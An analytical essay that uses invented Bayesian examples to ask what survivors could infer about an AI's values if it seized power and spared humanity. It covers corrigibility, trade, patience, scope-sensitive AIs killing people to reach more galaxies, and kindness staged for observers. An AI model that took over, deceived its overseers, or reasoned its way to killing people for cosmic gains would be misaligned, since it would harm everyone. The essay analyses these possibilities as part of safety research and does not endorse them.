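In the essay that Forethought republished, Davidson starts by assuming that AIs' values range from good to bad and that only AIs whose values fall below some line seize power. The wider the range, the further below the line those AIs typically fall. Suppose that AIs' values score 60 out of 100 on average and follow a bell curve, and that AIs scoring under 40 take over. The AIs that take over average about 36 if the standard deviation (a measure of spread) is 10 points, and about 22 if it is 30. Davidson thinks the range is very wide because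 people know so little about what future AIs will value.

He then says this picture isn't quite right. Almost any long-term goal is easier to reach with more power, so even an AI with excellent goals may want to take over. The main restraint on an AI is a drive to cooperate and to respect law, property and freedom. He concludes that a takeover is strong evidence that developers failed to make the AI cooperative, but only moderate evidence that they failed to give it good values.

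An invented example shows how the two can come apart. Imagine that training could have produced any one of 100 AIs, all equally likely:

| | Partly humanlike values | Other values |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperative | 45 | 35 |
| Uncooperative | 4 | 16 |

If cooperative AIs never take over, and uncooperative ones are all equally likely to, a takeover reduces the chance that the AI is cooperative from 80% to zero, and the chance that it has partly humanlike values from 49% to 20%. The size of the drop to 20% depends on how often the same mistakes spoil both traits. If cooperation failed for reasons unrelated to values, the chance of partly humanlike values would stay at 49%.

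There is some reason to think the failures could be separate. Davidson mentions the view, associated with Soares and Yudkowsky's institute, that *corrigibility*, a willingness to accept correction, is unnatural for a capable mind. Lukas Finnveden makes the same point in Forethought's *Project Ideas* (2024). He thinks that even if developers can't make an AI corrigible, they might still be able to make it less spiteful or give it some wish for humans to do well.

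Developers also treat safe conduct and good values as separate aims. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes the character the company wants its Claude models to have, asks Claude to value human oversight for its own sake, even if Anthropic's reasons don't persuade Claude. It also considers each combination of safe or unsafe conduct with good or bad values. Anthropic thinks that if a model had good values but wasn't safe, people might well avoid catastrophe, but would be lucky to do so.

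Commenters on the original version of the Forethought essay were less hopeful. One argued that an AI that takes over clearly lacks the values its developers intended, so its goals are unpredictable. Reinforcement learning has often taught neural networks goals that their trainers didn't want. In a well-known type of failure, a network meant to identify tumours learns to identify rulers instead. Another commenter replied that this shows only that AIs may care about the wrong thing, not that humans will be unable to understand it. The first accepted the distinction, but expected the goals of more complex systems to be harder to put into human terms. In any case, an understandable goal could still be of little benefit to survivors, for example if the AI wanted to fill the universe with rulers.

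A takeover is also evidence about how hard alignment was. One commenter thought that AIs that developers had narrowly failed to align would be more likely to keep some human values. Another pointed out that if alignment is hard, AIs are both more likely to take over and likely to have worse values when they do. Suppose alignment is equally likely to be easy or hard. If it is easy, 10% of AIs take over, and 50% of those have partly humanlike values. If it is hard, 80% take over, and 10% of those have such values. Most takeovers then happen when alignment is hard, so the chance that an AI that has taken over has partly humanlike values is about 14%. Ignoring what the takeover implies about the difficulty of alignment would give 30%, the average of 50% and 10%.

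A takeover is also evidence about the AI's patience. Greenblatt argues in his notes for Redwood Research that most kinds of impatience make a takeover less likely. Much of what an impatient AI wanted might have lost its value by the time it won, and it would be more willing to accept a deal from humans. The AIs that do take over should therefore be more patient than most and mind a month's delay less. This makes people more likely to survive, but it also makes their survival less informative, because a patient AI needs only a weak reason to spare them.

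### A worked example

Survivors can combine the sparing with what they already know by using *Bayes' rule*:

P(H | S) = P(S | H) × P(H) / P(S)

Here H is an explanation and S is the event that the AI spared people. P(H) is how probable the explanation was after the takeover but before anyone knew whether people would live. P(S | H) is the chance of sparing if the explanation is true, and P(S) is the average chance of sparing across all the explanations, weighted by their probabilities.

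All the numbers that follow are invented. After a takeover, there is a 20% chance that the AI has partly humanlike values, a 20% chance that it has a narrow care for existing humans, and a 60% chance that it doesn't care about them at all. An AI that respects existing agents without sharing their goals can go in the second group, since it also protects people without sharing their plans for the galaxies. AIs in the first two groups spare people 80% of the time. The rest of the time, something like a war with a rival AI gets in the way. AIs that don't care spare people 40% of the time, for trade or out of caution. Then

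P(S) = 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.56

and the chance of partly humanlike values, given that people are alive, is 0.16 / 0.56, or about 29%.

Suppose that a universe under partly humanlike values is worth 30% of the best possible one, and that one under any other values is worth 2%. Published estimates disagree far too much to settle these figures. The table shows how the result changes if trade and caution are less common.

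| | Humanlike values | Narrow care | No care | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before anyone knows whether people will live | 20% | 20% | 60% | 7.6% |
| People live, and uncaring AIs spare them 40% of the time | 29% | 29% | 43% | 10.0% |
| People live, and uncaring AIs spare them 5% of the time | 46% | 46% | 9% | 14.8% |
| People live, and uncaring AIs never spare them | 50% | 50% | 0% | 16.0% |

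Being spared raises the expected value of the universe by about a third if uncaring AIs often trade, and nearly doubles it if they rarely do. Even if they never trade, the chance of humanlike values can't rise above 50%, because narrow care and humanlike values predict survival equally well, with a likelihood ratio of 1 in every row.

News that the AI had killed everyone would have lowered the expected value from 7.6% to about 4.5%. The two possible results, weighted by their probabilities, average to the original figure (0.56 × 10% + 0.44 × 4.5% ≈ 7.6%). Someone who expects to be greatly reassured by sparing should therefore already worry about what its absence would mean.

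The starting odds of humanlike values versus narrow care matter even more. Finnveden doubts that developers would ever get something as complex as human values into an AI without a highly targeted effort. He finds it more plausible that some training methods would commonly produce a simple wish for humans to do well by their own standards. Someone who agreed with him might start with 5% for humanlike values and 35% for narrow care. Sparing would then raise the chance of humanlike values from 5% to only about 7%, and the expected value from 3.4% to 4%. Even with no trade, the chance of humanlike values would reach only 12.5%.

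We can do a similar calculation with published guesses about why an AI might spare people. One reader of the Redwood Research notes put about 1% on the AI caring about people for its own reasons, 1% on trade with humans in other branches of history, and 5 to 10% on dealings with aliens. If these are the only ways to survive and they don't overlap, finding people alive would raise the reader's estimate for care from 1% to between 8% and 14%. In the discussion under the notes, Greenblatt thought that care and trade were each more than 50% likely, and that trade was more important. If we suppose this means 55% for care and 70% for trade, and that the two are independent and either is enough, survival would raise the estimate for care from 55% to about 64%.

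So the pessimist's estimate would grow at least eightfold and Greenblatt's by less than a fifth, because survival would surprise the pessimist much more. Both would still consider trade the more likely reason. These estimates also count narrow care, so the chance of humanlike values would be even lower.

Survival can be evidence even though nobody would have been around to notice the alternative. If fifty marksmen fire at a prisoner and all miss, she has reason to suspect that they missed on purpose, although she wouldn't have lived to notice if they had hit her.

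### Humane AIs that don't spare

The example assumes that an AI with partly humanlike values would usually spare people, but it might not if its values are scope-sensitive. According to the *Encyclopedia of Astrophysics* (2025), most galaxies in pictures such as the Hubble Deep Field are already so far away that light leaving them now will never reach us. *A Map of the Universe* estimates that radio signals from Earth will only ever pass about 2 × 10²¹ stars, and that a month's delay would put about 33 billion of those out of reach.

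If each star could support as many happy people as now live on Earth, an AI that wanted as many happy lives as possible would be giving up 33 billion such populations to save the one on Earth. It could kill everyone without ill will. Greenblatt has pointed out that an agent that cares only about how matter ends up has no reason to favour whoever is already using some of it. A commenter on his notes estimated that the matter needed to keep one person comfortable for a second could do as much computing as all the computers that existed at the time would do in about 3 billion years. A reader of that estimate suspected that their own values, after enough reflection, would favour a universe without biological humans. They called the thought rather heretical but weren't convinced it was wrong.

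Suppose AIs with partly humanlike values spare people only 30% of the time, while uncaring AIs still spare people 40% of the time and the rest of the example is unchanged. Learning that people are alive now lowers the chance of humanlike values from 20% to about 13%, and the expected value of the universe from 7.6% to 5.7%. If the AI had killed everyone, an alien astronomer who found out should raise their estimate of the chance of humanlike values to about 26%.

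Sparing counts in favour of humanlike values only if AIs with those values spare people more often than the other AIs do on average. In the example, the others spare people 50% of the time. If trade is rare, and uncaring AIs spare people only 5% of the time, the average for the others falls to about 24%. Then, even if humane AIs spared people only 30% of the time, being spared would raise the chance that the AI has humanlike values from 20% to 24%. So sparing counts against humanlike values only if humane AIs are often in a hurry and uncaring ones often have something to gain from sparing people.

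If only some humane AIs are in a hurry, being spared can make humanlike values more likely and still lower the expected value of the future. Suppose half of the humane AIs are ambitious maximisers that spare people 30% of the time, and the other half are gentler AIs that spare people 80% of the time. A total utilitarian might value the first kind's universe at 50% of the best and the second kind's at 10%, because only the first kind tries to get as much good as possible out of every galaxy. The average for humane AIs is still 30%. Being spared now raises the chance of humanlike values slightly, from 20% to just under 22%. But it also suggests that the AI, if humane, is one of the gentler ones, so the expected value falls from 7.6% to 6.1%.

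A non-utilitarian might swap the two scores, reasoning that an AI willing to kill its makers for a few more stars is likely to build something monstrous. The expected value then rises from 7.6% to 10%. So two people could agree about every probability in the example and still disagree about whether being spared should raise the value we expect from the galaxies.

An AI may also kill people because it is weak. Greenblatt expects less powerful AIs to kill a larger share of the population, since they would be less sure of winning otherwise. An AI that cared about people could do terrible things if it thought it might lose everything, as human governments have done in wars they considered just. Killing is therefore weaker evidence of alien values if people could still have stopped the AI than if it had nothing to fear.

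### What would tell survivors more

Survivors would know how the AI had treated them, not just that it had spared them. Some kinds of treatment would fit certain explanations for why it spared them much better than others.

| What the survivors find | What it makes less likely | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The AI gives people a large share of the galaxies | Narrow care, and most trade or caution | A very generous buyer |
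| People live freely, and not as stored scans | Caution, or hope of a later sale | Both kinds of care, respect for agents, and buyers who want people to be free |
| The AI also looks after other species | A narrow care for humans | Respect for agents, or a wish to impress |
| The AI is generous where nobody could see or repay it | Trade and caution | Both kinds of care, and respect for agents |
| The AI spared people while they could still harm it | Any weak motive | Strong attachment of any kind, or a need for allies |

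Nearly every explanation for an AI sparing humanity is compatible with it giving people a trillionth of what it has, so a gift of that size barely helps us choose between them. A gift that takes nothing from the giver is even less informative. A commenter on the Forethought essay collected experiments with older language models, including one in which GPT-3.5 cooperated about 65% of the time in a game where humans cooperated 37% of the time, but noted that the models had no money to win or lose.

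Giving people a tenth of the galaxies to use as they liked would be strong evidence of humanlike values. Suppose that, among AIs that spare people, 40% of humane ones would give that much, compared with 5% of those with narrow care and 2% of uncaring ones. In the original example, the gift would raise the chance of humanlike values from 29% to 83%. It would also be valuable in itself, because people could build something good with their tenth even if the AI wasted the rest.

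It matters that the AI gives the galaxies to people rather than just losing them through delay, because an AI with an absolute rule against killing would accept the delay no matter what it wanted to build.

An AI that hopes to sell humanity to aliens, or just wants to keep the option, can store everyone's brain scans. If it lets people live freely on Earth instead, it probably has a stronger motive. But we still couldn't tell whether the AI has humanlike values or narrow care, because both can lead an AI to want people to live well.

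A humane AI in a hurry might scan everyone and let them live happily as software, since that would delay it less than building shelters. Greenblatt has noted that running the scans would take so few resources on a cosmic scale that an AI with any motive to run them probably would. Running them therefore wouldn't show whether the AI cares about the people in them, but leaving them off for a thousand years would be good evidence that it doesn't.

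**Care for other species.** If an AI protected whales and crows as carefully as people, its concern would be hard to explain as a fondness for humans in particular. But the concern might still be for show. *Epistle to the Successor*, written as a letter to a future AI, advises it to sustain the conditions that humanity and other life on Earth need, as a signal to possible future collaborators. An AI that took this advice would protect other species for the same reason it protected people.

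How the AI treated animals would reveal more than whether it kept them alive. An AI that only wanted to look respectful could fence off the Amazon and leave it alone. One that quietly cured wild deer of parasites would seem to care how the deer felt, and that concern could plausibly affect how it treated any minds it created elsewhere. Helping only the animals that people were fond of would be less informative, because an AI that cared only about people might do that to please them.

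Generosity that nobody could see or repay is the best evidence that an AI did not spare humanity for trade or out of caution. Another commenter on the Forethought essay argued that conquerors were sometimes nice to other people because they still needed those people's cooperation. An AI that has just taken over may also have practical reasons to be kind. Greenblatt mentions that killing fewer people could help it keep human allies for a while. Mercy during the takeover is therefore less informative about the AI's values than mercy years later, when it no longer needs anybody.

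The same applies to an AI that spares people only as a hedge against unseen aliens. *Why ASI Might Preserve Its Progenitors* calls this kind of sparing "a conditional and temporary reprieve". An AI that went on protecting people after it had searched enough of the universe to stop worrying would be acting on some other motive. If 90% of AIs that cared about people would do so, but only 10% of merely cautious ones, continued protection would favour care over caution by nine to one.

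Survivors can't easily know when an AI believes nobody is watching. If they discover a secret kindness, the AI may have meant them to discover it. An AI that thinks it could be in a simulation may never believe it is unobserved. Developers may also have trained it to act as if it were always under observation. Anthropic, for example, asks Claude to behave the same whether or not it thinks someone is testing it. If that habit lasted, the AI's public conduct would be better evidence of its private conduct, but survivors would need to know that the habit had lasted.

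How much sparing should change our expectations depends partly on how people had treated AIs before the takeover. Finnveden suggests that an AI with a sense of justice might be kinder to humans if they had taken the welfare of AIs seriously. In that case, its kindness could be repayment. If the AI was generous to people who had treated it badly, repayment would be a poor explanation, and a more general kindness would become more likely.

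Sparing people would be stronger evidence about the AI's values if it put the AI's power at real risk, because the AI could then lose far more than it would from a delay. Suppose that leaving people alive gave them a 1% chance of defeating the AI. By sparing them, it would be risking a hundredth of everything it hoped to gain, which is 600 million times what it would lose from a month's delay. If survivors knew that the AI had understood this danger and had not thought killing people even more dangerous, they could rule out a faint preference or a minor hedge as its motive. They could not rule out a strong attachment to existing humans that had no bearing on how it would use the galaxies.

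Several encouraging signs together may be weaker evidence of humanlike values than they seem. Suppose people are free, the forests are intact, and the AI has given humanity a few thousand stars. Suppose also that each of these facts is five times as likely if the AI has humanlike values as if it is acting for gain. If the facts are independent, together they favour humanlike values by 125 to one. But an AI acting for gain might have provided all three in one deal with a single buyer who loves humanity. Once survivors allowed for such a buyer, the second and third signs would add little to the first.

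Survivors could also look at what the AI was building away from Earth. That would be more direct evidence of its aims than anything it did on Earth, though probably not at first. An AI that wanted music and one that wanted paperclips would both begin by building solar collectors, factories and probes, and survivors might not be able to tell them apart until the probes had arrived somewhere and started the work they were sent to do.
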